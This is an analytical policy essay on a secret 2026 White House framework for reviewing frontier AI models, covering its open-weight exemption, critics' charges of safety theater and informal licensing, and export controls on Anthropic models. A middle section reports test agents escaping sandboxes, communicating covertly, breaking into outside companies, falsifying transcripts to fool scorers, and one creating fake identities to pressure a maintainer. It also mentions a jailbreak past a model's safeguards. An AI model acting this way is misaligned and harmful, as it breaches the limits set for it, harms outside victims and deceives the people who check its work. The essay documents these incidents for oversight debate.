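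Three people familiar with the policy gave Politico a similar account (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). Axios added that the framework explicitly states that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after release.

None of these reports quotes an official explaining the exemption, but the administration has explained why it likes open models. On the same day, Cairncross called open source "vital" and said he wanted American versions to become the "preferential adoption by planet Earth". He was on stage with Misha Laskin, the chief executive of Reflection AI, one of the companies the White House had briefed on the draft order in May. According to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026), the administration has also said that open models cost less, help academic research,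 and let organizations use AI without sending sensitive information to an outside provider. Its 2025 AI Action Plan also argued that American open models could become global standards. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot were competing for that position with cheap and increasingly capable models. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* described the exemption as a possible sign that the administration wanted more American ones.

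Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia had made the same case through a coalition, Gao reports, arguing that open models increase competition and improve cyber defense, and that early restrictions would leave the market to a few closed developers. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that openness makes AI more secure and spreads innovation faster. Huang was in Washington the week before the August meeting and saw Trump and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, according to Axios. Mitchell reports that he also saw Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, one of the three officials responsible for the framework. The final text is dated July 31, the Friday of that week. The timing suggests that Huang may have influenced the exemption, but no report describes what he asked for, and officials may have settled on it earlier.

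The main objection is that nobody can recall published weights. An order like the one that took two Anthropic models offline in June would leave every downloaded copy of an open-weight model running, and users can remove the safeguards from their copies, as PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) points out. A review before release is therefore more valuable for an open model than for a closed one. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still help, but only at the right chokepoints.

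The exemption affects only open models that are good enough at hacking to cross the NSA's threshold, since weaker models would not be covered anyway. Those are the models cyber defenders would most want to see first. Supporters of the exemption could reply that open models were less capable, as Dahlkamp and colleagues noted in August, but that would not justify exempting the ones that cross the threshold.

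Reviewing American open models does nothing about Chinese ones, because the framework relies on companies wanting to stay in the government's "good graces", and "China doesn't care about that", a source told Axios (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). This is a possible argument for exempting American developers, but it would be stronger if the review were burdensome or compulsory rather than a voluntary test of up to 30 days. The administration's enthusiasm for open models explains why it wants them to succeed, but it is a weaker explanation for why it would not want to review them.

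Officials may have seen the problem with excluding open models. Mitchell reported on August 5, a day after the meeting, that they were considering extending the framework to them. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), summarizing the Wall Street Journal's reporting, likewise said that open models could face review later if their capabilities jumped. By August 13 the plan sounded firmer. PYMNTS, citing WIRED, wrote that the White House was preparing to include open models once they reached the frontier. This would remove most of the objection, because the framework would cover the dangerous open models and exempt only weaker ones.

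No public decision seems to have followed. The White House's August list of 15 technologies critical to national security did not include open-weight AI (Stan, 2026, *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*). In mid-October, Conner still listed the question of which models the framework covers as unanswered. The separate dispute over Chinese models was also unsettled. Zhou (2026) found procurement bans and technical defenses but no general prohibition in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*. As far as outsiders can tell, the August 4 exemption still stands, although officials could have ended it in a revised text without announcing the change.

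## The case that the framework is safety theater

Safety theater means measures that look protective but do little to reduce danger. Gizmodo's *While AI Keeps Going Rogue, Trump’s Safety Theater Makes No Sense* applied the phrase to the framework in the week of the August 4 meeting. The article conceded that a framework for assessing AI might look like a serious response, but argued that the effort was "just more hand-waving" without enforcement or standards for companies to follow. It also wrongly stated that the June order had classified the framework, though its argument does not depend on that.

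Several politicians had already made the charge in other words when Trump signed the June order. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat who co-chairs the Congressional Artificial Intelligence Caucus, objected that companies could still release powerful models without "meaningful evaluation or review" (Beyer, in *AI Caucus Co-Chair Beyer Response to Trump’s Latest AI Executive Order*). Senator Bernie Sanders said the order "does almost nothing to protect Americans", according to the law firm King & Spalding. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, was milder, calling the order a step in the right direction that "lacks real teeth" (Gottheimer, 2026, in *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order*).

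In Techdirt's *Trump's AI Framework Is So Bad* (2026), Mike Masnick offered a more cynical version. He suspected that the White House was hiding the text because it would show incompetence or which companies the administration had allowed to write the rules. He cited New York Times reporting that executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta feared Anthropic and OpenAI would persuade the White House to adopt tighter restrictions, and had privately built a case for open models. The reporting is good evidence that companies lobbied, but not of what the seven pages contain, and Masnick qualified his point about the companies with a "maybe".

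Critics argue that the framework is safety theater because companies may decline to take part, nobody can penalize them for declining, the public has no standard to judge them by, and the tests cover cyber capability but not other dangers.

### Testing the premises

The order lets companies decline the review. The Congressional Research Service warned in July that this could leave gaps if a major developer stayed out. The companies that skipped the review would probably be those with the most reason to, because they were behind schedule or worried about their models' results. Gottheimer thought Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview showed that "good actors" would come forward, but he did not trust that this would remain the norm.

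The leading developers did cooperate with the government in summer 2026. OpenAI had held back GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and Google said on July 21 that it had given officials its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release, Forlini reports. The Center for American Progress considers the framework voluntary "in name only" because of the pressure on companies. At least the largest companies were therefore less free to decline in practice than the voluntary terms suggest. But the OpenAI and Google examples predate the framework, so they cannot show that it improved anything.

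Section 3 also has no penalty, but as Just Security noted, the White House could not have imposed a permit system without a statute, so the complaint about enforcement applies at least as much to Congress. A more serious gap, as Beyer pointed out, is that the order sets up ways to find threats but no procedure for responding to them. A fine for refusing a test would not fill that gap, though the unpublished framework might. Officials could also fall back on export controls, as they did in June, but a company and its testers would be better off knowing in advance who decides what happens after a bad result.

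The third premise needs rewording because the government does have a standard, the NSA's secret threshold, but uses it only to determine which models are covered. The order does not define a result that a covered model must achieve before release, so the public could not judge a model's safety from the threshold even if it were published. Aya Ibrahim, a senior fellow at the research group AI Now Institute, said that the public "can't scrutinize the quality or the relevance of the benchmarks". The order does allow officials to share assessments with researchers as well as developers, as the law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, but only where the officials think it appropriate.

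The public may also have been losing another source of test results. Gizmodo reported that, before the directive that prompted Senator Budd's letter, CAISI had been telling the public about the capabilities of models it tested. Secret tests can still be good ones, but secrecy makes it hard for both the administration and its critics to show whether the framework protects anyone.

The fourth premise is true of the order, because its benchmark covers only cyber capability. Gottheimer also wanted the government to see models that could help create new biological weapons. The Congressional Research Service sees the order as part of a shift from AI safety, which includes aligning models with human values, to AI security, which includes protecting systems from attack. The framework's reported definition of a covered model may be broader than the order's.

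A cyber benchmark measures how well a model can break into systems when someone tells it to. It also reveals little about whether the model will break into systems that nobody asked it to touch, as models did in the incidents that summer.

Even if all four premises are true, they do not establish that the framework is safety theater, because they describe what it lacks and the charge is about its effects. A critic also has to show that a voluntary, secret review of models' hacking skills would find little or change little, which depends on how well such tests work. The charge also fits poorly with the administration's refusal to show the framework to the public, since safety theater is meant to be seen. It fits better with the reported plan to promote the unpublished text at a public event.

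### The break-in at Hugging Face

On July 21, two weeks before the critics wrote, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped an isolated environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were running as agents, meaning each copy used software tools to work through a long task on its own.

OpenAI let three outside researchers spend six days at the company investigating. Two came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) traced the attack to a set of hacking exercises that OpenAI had started running on July 7. OpenAI intended to keep the agents separate, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and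 files between July 8 and July 13. About 700 joined the attack, in which agents ran their own code on Hugging Face's servers.

The exercises were part of the cause. Their creators estimate that 30% to 40% cannot be solved in the intended way, and agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked, and less to steal answers. In their written reasoning, the agents acknowledged that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries. Those the researchers found were small trials of a way to fool the scorer, and the agents' reasoning about such tampering did not mention fooling people.

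The agents had other victims besides Hugging Face. They used a computing environment that belonged to a customer of the cloud company Modal, and OpenAI has said that they compromised parts of its own infrastructure. The researchers did not examine the compromise at OpenAI, which fell outside the agreed scope. They had so much material that they relied on other AI agents to read most of it, and they expect some errors remain. The basic numbers are probably sound, but the account of motives is less certain.

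In a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators called the incident "a major warning shot" and thought it might be the last.

### Incidents at Anthropic and the UK institute

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models gained unauthorized access to the systems of three outside organizations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding with the company that ran the test environment.

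The worst incident involved Claude Opus 4.7, which obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's real data. In all four runs, the model recognized that the system was real and continued. Mythos 5 published malicious software that was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. It then used credentials from a security company to go further into that company's infrastructure. An unreleased research model compromised a third organization's application but stopped after concluding that its target was real. Two of the three organizations had noticed nothing until Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third.

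The UK's AI Security Institute published its own report on August 4, the day of the White House meeting. *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to put malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the volunteer maintainer, who refused the code. The institute found no resulting harm but acknowledged that several cases came close.

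The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, and OpenAI and Anthropic had also run their tests without the usual filters. The incidents are therefore a poor guide to how the products behave for ordinary customers, but they were not harmless, because they affected real people and companies.

### Whether the framework would have applied

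About 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to put into production, according to Wijk and colleagues. The government's 30 days are counted back from a model's release to trusted partners, and a model that never leaves the company has no such release. OpenAI could still have asked whether the model was covered, but nothing would have prompted it to, and the framework reportedly favors models close to public release.

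The other 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is more awkward for the administration. Forlini reports that the government worked closely with OpenAI before GPT-5.6's public debut on July 9. The attack was well underway on July 11, so a model the government had just reviewed took part in a major break-in two days after its release. This is weaker evidence against reviews than it sounds, because the framework did not exist yet and the filters were off, and Wijk and colleagues think the filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. But the case does show that a model can pass a review and launch while its developer is using it in a much more dangerous way.

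The earliest of the three Anthropic incidents dates from April, before Trump signed the order. The research model raises the same problem as OpenAI's. Mythos 5, one of the two models the government forced offline in June, is the one the framework would most likely cover, given its skill at hacking. Anthropic did not say when the Mythos 5 incident took place. Even with the framework in force, Anthropic's own tests could easily have come before the government's, since a developer has to test a model's hacking skills to know whether to submit it.

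The British incident happened between July 25 and July 28, when GPT-5.6 was already public and American officials had worked with Anthropic on the security of Mythos 5, so a review that ends before release would have been over. CAISI's older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI were better in this respect because, according to the Congressional Research Service, they gave the government access to major models before and after release. The June order provides only for access before release.

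From what outsiders know of the framework, it would probably have prevented none of these incidents. This strongly supports a narrower criticism than safety theater, which is that the framework checks models at the wrong time. AISI drew a similar lesson, writing that harm can come from capable agents inside a research setting as well as from people who misuse public models. The administration designed the framework mainly to address misuse, and the incidents are little evidence of how well it would do that.

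They do suggest that the review could itself create a danger. To measure a model's full hacking ability, government testers may well have to switch off its filters, as the British institute did. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks every organization that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to block internet access by default and monitor each run as it happens. The high-security storage and detailed logs that Axios' sources described might serve the same purpose, but nobody has said publicly whether the NSA's testers follow such rules.

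### Early warning without compulsion

The best reply to the critics is that an American review could produce warnings like Britain's without any power to block a release. The British institute could test Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol so thoroughly because it was a trusted partner of their developers. Its security staff noticed unusual traffic on July 28 and stopped all the runs within about an hour. A week later, the institute had told GitHub, which hosted the software project, and published its findings.

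Companies acted on warnings too. Anthropic took several steps that no regulator had ordered. It began its search on July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and had found all three incidents by the next day. It then paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models, and resumed them only after setting the new rules for testers. It also built a monitor that blocks a model's attempts to escape a test environment. In July Anthropic had considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's values. By August 31 it also blamed the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task.

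Some of these warnings were not very early, however. At least one of Anthropic's incidents went unnoticed from April until late July. OpenAI's agents had been using unauthorized message boards during training since May, according to a company presentation that Wijk and colleagues cite.

The company also keeps much of the control over a voluntary investigation. OpenAI chose the dates that the METR and Redwood researchers could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. The investigation did not cover how effective OpenAI's safeguards were, and the researchers could not run the research model that carried out most of the attack. They praised OpenAI for sharing more than a thousand transcripts and wrote that it had redacted nothing else important to their conclusions. But they also acknowledged that their worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators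 had affected their judgment calls during drafting and editing. OpenAI published its own findings the same day, but the headline of *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) referred to what the company "still hasn't disclosed".

A warning under the framework might not reach as many people as these did. Axios' sources said that the framework has no process for reporting incidents publicly, so a finding could reach only officials and a few trusted partners. A hospital on the list of partners would still benefit, but the maintainer of a small software project, like the one the agent targeted in July, would probably hear nothing.

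Some observers valued the June order more for the system it created than for its requirements. Ropes & Gray (2026), a law firm, saw "significant institutional architecture" in the NSA's benchmarks and the review window. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) argued that section 3 lays the groundwork for a workable mandatory system, despite its clause against licensing. If so, even a weak voluntary review has some value, because Congress could later make it compulsory without having to build a system from scratch.

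## The case that the framework is licensing without a law

Other critics have the opposite worry, that companies cannot safely refuse an officially voluntary review. On the left, Adam Conner argued in an August piece for the Center for American Progress that Trump now decides what standards frontier models must meet, who gets early access to them and when companies can release them, all without explicit authority from Congress. On the right, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, complained of a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime", as Nolan reported.

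Neither man could cite the framework's text, and the June order disclaims any licensing. They rely instead on how the government treated Anthropic and OpenAI in June, before the framework existed. Conner accepts that no single step created a licensing regime but argues that the steps together amount to one. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI, thinks an "informal" regime has existed since Mythos.

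Frazier and Rozenshtein had explained in late May how this could happen, although they supported the draft order. They shared Sacks's worry that a voluntary program could become compulsory, and warned that officials who help choose the trusted partners could use that role to favor some companies over others. But they thought abandoning the order would be worse because officials would still get access to models through back channels on terms set case by case. Trump signed the order a week later, and officials negotiated case by case anyway while they worked on the framework.

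### The order against Anthropic

On Tuesday, June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two products built on the same model. Fable 5, the public version, had filters meant to block dangerous hacking requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of organizations that defend computer systems. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that before the launch, the company, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and others together spent thousands of hours looking for ways around Fable's safeguards.

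At 5:21 p.m. that Friday, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses these letters to tell a company privately that it needs a license for a particular export. The requirement takes effect immediately, with no public comment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says Commerce has regularly sent such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, but calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Anthropic now needed a license before it could give either model to any foreign national anywhere, including its own employees in the United States. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Bloomberg's account in News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI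 models* (2026).

Americans were still allowed to use both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that the British institute lost access while it was testing them. The R Street Institute objected that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, because enforcement relies on tracking goods by serial number.

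The administration and Anthropic disagree about why the government acted. Lutnick's letter mentioned a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to a Reuters story in the Miami Herald. The immediate cause was a report by Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, a way of getting a model past its safeguards. Fable 5 had identified several vulnerabilities for them and written code to exploit one. Sacks said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein 2026) gives both this account and Anthropic's reply that the jailbreak was narrow and the vulnerabilities minor. Rozenshtein later joined Anthropic's staff, according to his Lawfare biography.

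Anthropic's tests support its side of the technical argument. Anthropic reports in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could write the same exploit, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its weaker models. If so, the Amazon researchers got nothing from Fable 5 that they could not have got elsewhere. That makes a worldwide ban after three days look hasty, though it would not prove that Fable 5 was safe, since somebody might have used a similar trick to get more out of it.

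BIS head Jeffrey Kessler defended the decision before a House committee in July. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, referring to reports that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House. He said the government had evaluated the risk itself, and he pointed to CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center. According to S&P Global (2026), he also said that no other department had formally reviewed the letter and that the law did not require it. Anthropic's account slightly weakens his appeal to CAISI, because the company says the center's researchers tested Fable's old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong.

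Lutnick lifted the license requirement in stages. On June 26 he exempted certain trusted partners and their foreign employees, along with Anthropic's foreign staff, from the requirement for Mythos 5. On June 30, 18 days after the first letter, he withdrew the requirement for both models, and Fable 5 became publicly available again the next day.

In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks proactively, work with officials on protocols and strengthen Fable's filters, according to *Coleman’s AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)*. A new filter blocked the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupted harmless programming work more often. Anthropic also promised the government early access to future models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, as well as staff and computing power for testing them. The compulsory order thus ended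 in voluntary commitments much like those later requested under the framework.

Anthropic had already worked with government testers before the launch, so the government did not punish it for skipping a review. If Sacks is right, the government punished it for refusing an informal request afterward, which means that completing a review may not protect a company.

### The launch of GPT-5.6

While Anthropic's models were still offline, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office asked OpenAI to give GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. On June 24, Altman discussed the model with Lutnick, who wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of the government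 had tested and approved it, according to one source. The source said officials had intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability.

Two days later, OpenAI released the model to around 20 companies, Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports. OpenAI told Roytburg and Nolan that it sent customers' names to the government and received feedback on them. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that the most powerful version had found flaws in the software behind Chrome and Firefox but had not built a complete working attack on its own. That put it below the most serious level on OpenAI's own scale of cyber risk. OpenAI added that this kind of government access process should not become the "long-term default", because it kept the best tools from cyber defenders, businesses and foreign partners.

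CAISI then did more testing, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On July 7, a source told Mitchell that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. A White House official disputed the phrase, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on July 9, 13 days after the limited preview began.

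The official was right about the law, because no statute or order required OpenAI to get permission. But the company had wanted an open launch in June, limited it at the government's request, and launched fully only after more tests and meetings. Companies trying to predict what will happen to their next model will give more weight to that sequence than to the denial.

Kessler gave the critics better evidence at the July hearing. Ami Bera, a California Democrat, asked whether the government could compel the next frontier developer to come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the pathway in the June order. The order's disclaimer says that participation creates no licensing requirement, but the official in charge of export licenses was presenting those licenses as a reason to participate.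 He did not need to threaten a particular company, because every developer had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

Launches after GPT-5.6 give less support to the licensing argument. Officials got an early look at Google's 3.5 Flash Cyber in July, and there is no sign that they delayed it. Coleman reports that OpenAI said in early August it would roll out its next model more slowly. But OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack two weeks earlier, so it may have had its own reasons for caution.

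If a company declined a review, launched a powerful cyber model and faced no retaliation, that would be good evidence against the critics. But outsiders would struggle to recognize such a case, because the NSA's threshold is secret and developers do not have to announce whether they took part. An unreviewed model might have fallen below the threshold.

### What the law allows

Conner calls the Anthropic letter a "stark contradiction" of the June order's clause against mandatory licensing. The letter contradicted the clause politically but probably not legally, since the clause covers only section 3 and Lutnick relied on export law. For the same reason, the White House was wrong to cite the clause as though it ruled out any mandatory license. Anthropic had been under an actual license requirement for most of June.

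Lutnick's letter cited two provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other, in the Export Administration Regulations, lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

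The government's biggest legal problem is that using a model over the internet may not be an export. A customer sends a question and receives an answer, while the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. BIS issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that companies have relied on to treat remote use of cloud software as outside export control, and they were still on its website in June. In January, the House passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought Commerce did not yet have that power.

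If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States, export law treats this as an export to that person's home country. But BIS said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out. The rule also excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though an engineer can sometimes work backward from it to the source code. People who use Fable 5 don't see its code or its weights.

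Commerce could reply that enough access to a model eventually gives away the technology behind it, because a developer can train its own model on huge numbers of the other model's answers. Anthropic has itself warned that Chinese companies do this, which is called distillation. The comparison with object code counts against the argument, because the mere possibility of reconstructing the source does not make object code subject to the rule.

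Rozenshtein suggested a more promising theory, based on the regulations' definition of technology, which includes information necessary to develop or use controlled items. Some of those items are tools for cyberattacks, so a model's answer that explains how to build one might be controlled technology, and sending it to a foreigner would clearly be a release. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models themselves and did not mention any category of answers. To justify a ban on all foreign use, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to stop dangerous answers, which is what the two sides disagreed about.

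Even if access is an export, the letter went well beyond the danger it described. The military intelligence provision concerns particular countries, but the license requirement applied equally to a Canadian programmer and a Russian spy.

Commerce would have a stronger legal case if it controlled only the weights, which are more clearly technology. Such a rule would barely affect ordinary customers, who never receive the weights, but it would affect Anthropic's foreign researchers. Rozenshtein warned that it could shut out some of the people needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

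Other statutes also have gaps. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the basis for many American sanctions, covers a wider range of transactions, and the Treasury has used it to restrict some cloud services to Russia. But it bars controls on "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. The Defense Production Act gives the president powers over industry for national defense. Biden used it to require reports from AI companies, but Trump had not invoked it by July, according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*.

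Rozenshtein considered the legal framework for the Anthropic letter plausible, while Harvard Law Review called its backing "novel and uncertain". These views are fairly close, since Commerce had a real statute but stretched it, perhaps too far. "Licensing without a law" therefore slightly exaggerates what happened to Anthropic, but it fairly describes what happened to OpenAI, where officials do not seem to have invoked any law.

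### Who could go to court

A customer, not Anthropic, challenged the letter. Legion LegalTech, a California company that makes software for lawyers, sued on June 23 because its Canadian developers had lost access to Fable 5. It argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers and that no existing export category covers models in the cloud, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. Legion dropped the suit once access returned, so no court ruled on these questions. One of its lawyers, quoted in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), said that every company building on American AI still faced the same threat of "arbitrary disruption".

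Anthropic was already suing the government over the Pentagon's "supply chain risk" label, so it was evidently willing to sue. But during the ban, it said it was grateful to the administration for working to resolve the matter. Negotiating was probably the quicker way to get its products back. A developer loses sales every day its best model is offline, and the government can end a lawsuit at any time by lifting the restriction, as it did here.

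A company would also have few grounds for a future court challenge, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from the usual provisions for judicial review of federal agencies. The company would have to argue that Commerce had acted outside the statute altogether or violated the Constitution, for example by restricting speech.

OpenAI would have had even weaker grounds to sue, because it had agreed to a request, and a judge cannot strike down an order that nobody issued. An informal system is hard to challenge because a company has to defy the government before it has anything to bring to court. If officials had refused to "clear" GPT-5.6 in July, OpenAI could have launched anyway and waited to see whether Lutnick sent a letter.

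### The comparison with Biden's order

Trump had repealed Biden's 2023 order as a threat to innovation, but Thierer said the administration seemed "destined to give us something far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden had.

Biden's order required reports from companies that trained the largest models. The initial threshold was 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training, and it was lower for models trained mainly on biological data. A company over the threshold had to report to the government its training plans, how it protected its models' weights, and the results of its safety tests, including attempts to get around a model's safeguards. The order also directed the Commerce Department to require cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained powerful models on their computers.

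These duties were compulsory, and many Republicans and people in the industry considered Biden's use of the Defense Production Act an overreach. But a company that had filed its reports could release a model without waiting for an answer. The order was public, and developers could calculate for themselves whether a model crossed its numerical threshold.

Thierer is right that the new system is more arbitrary. A developer cannot calculate whether it is over a secret threshold, and Lutnick's letter to Anthropic gave no test that other companies could apply to their own models. Duncan (2026) reported that a bipartisan group of House members had to ask the administration whether Anthropic's rivals should expect similar treatment.

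Whether the system is also more burdensome depends on what one counts. Anthropic lost its two best products for 18 days and OpenAI waited 13 days for a full launch, while Biden's order held back no product at all. But the framework applies to far fewer models than a general reporting rule might, and a developer below the threshold may never have to file anything. The framework did not exist in June, so it would be unfair to blame it for the Anthropic ban. A future review that delayed a release for the full 30 days would still burden a company more than sending in test results.

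The missing reporting duty may have contributed to the June crisis. Axios noted that Biden's order had required companies to test for and report jailbreaks, among other things. One of its sources thought that an agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is might have prevented the export controls. That seems plausible, since the argument over Fable 5 was largely about whether a narrow jailbreak was serious enough to justify a recall.

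### Conner's fear of favoritism

Conner worries most about what a president could do with this power. He imagines the administration naming the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election but not the Democratic National Committee, which would give Republicans the best AI models first. He also imagines a president blocking one company's model while approving a competitor's, perhaps one in which his family has invested. Conner presents both cases as hypothetical, and there is no evidence that either has happened.

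The examples are still useful because they show what outsiders could not detect. As long as the trusted partners are unnamed, outsiders cannot tell whether the administration chose them for their role in defending hospitals or for their politics.

Anthropic's treatment comes closest to real evidence. The Pentagon had been fighting the company since February. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, one of the three officials in charge of the framework, celebrated the export controls by saying that events had proved him right to kick Anthropic "out of our building". Rozenshtein also noted reports that the government had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable cyber capabilities.

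But two weeks after the Anthropic letter, officials asked OpenAI to hold back its own flagship, so they were not restricting only a company they disliked. They then lifted the controls on Anthropic within three weeks. OpenAI received a request before its launch, while Anthropic received an order with penalties after its launch. Hostility could explain the difference, but so could timing, since an already public model cannot have a limited preview. Conner himself concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

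### Cooperation or pressure

The administration's defenders can argue that companies cooperated with the government because it suited them. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview in April although no one had ordered it to. A source told Axios that OpenAI was already working with officials on the GPT-5.6 release before Anthropic's models went offline, so fear of the same treatment cannot have started that cooperation. Altman afterward called the process "very productive". Anthropic even wants the government to have the legal power to block unsafe models, although it said the June letter did not meet its standards for a transparent and fair process.

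Developers also benefit from a review. Government testers may find a problem before criminals do, and a company can tell nervous customers that officials have examined its product. Nolan reports that some people in the industry expect customers to shift toward "government-approved" closed models, which would be very valuable to the companies that sell them.

This explains why developers were willing to let the government test their models, but it explains less well why OpenAI delayed its launch. Altman described the limited release as bad news, and the company defended it as "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks". If OpenAI had felt free to ignore the government, it could have released the model broadly straight away. Its defense makes sense only if it expected a launch against the government's wishes to go worse, whether because of export controls, damage to its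 reputation or the loss of goodwill in Washington.

The critics are therefore right that, at least that summer, the companies with the strongest closed models could not comfortably say no. It is less clear how far this applies to other developers. Those with weaker models probably have little to fear, and the framework exempted open-weight models, although the export-control statute has no specific exemption for them.

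Frazier and Rozenshtein's argument from May still has some force. A settled procedure with a 30-day limit would be better for developers than phone calls and surprise letters, and the framework might still provide one. But to answer the critics, it would also have to specify what happens after a review. Anthropic would have benefited in June from a promise that Commerce would not use export controls on a reviewed model without new evidence of danger, but no one who has described the framework has mentioned such a promise.

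## The case for publishing the framework

Publishing the seven pages would show whether they contain such a promise. People who otherwise disagree about AI policy asked the White House to publish them. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who wants federal oversight of frontier models, told Mitchell it was "disappointing" that officials had blocked the text's release. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who accepts that the benchmark may need to be secret, objected to hiding the rest. Theresa Payton, the former Bush official, said the country should not have to choose between national security and transparency.

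Critics who disagree about regulation can agree on publishing the framework because doing so would not commit anyone to more or less of it. Those who suspect the testing is only for show and those who suspect it amounts to licensing both need to read the framework to find out whether they are right.

### Who needs the text

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington nonprofit that has pushed for enforceable federal rules on advanced AI, argued on the general public's behalf in a post that Nolan quotes: "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." Publishing the framework would show who reviews a model and what those officials do if the model alarms them, so people could ask whether the officials had done it. The public still could not judge the tests, which would stay classified.

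Chris McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign-policy think tank, called the secrecy "baffling". According to Forlini, he said the country could not have "secret, voluntary rules to regulate the most important tech in the world". A rule that is both secret and voluntary is worse than one that is only secret or only voluntary, because it depends on whatever pressure officials apply in private, and outsiders cannot tell whether they apply it evenly. The government can at least enforce a secret rule if it is compulsory. If a voluntary rule is public, customers and journalists can ask a company whether it complies, and a company that drops out risks embarrassment.

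Smaller developers have a more practical complaint. *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* (Stan, 2026) cites Semafor reporting that the White House generally left small and open-source companies out of its August preview. Some smaller companies did attend.

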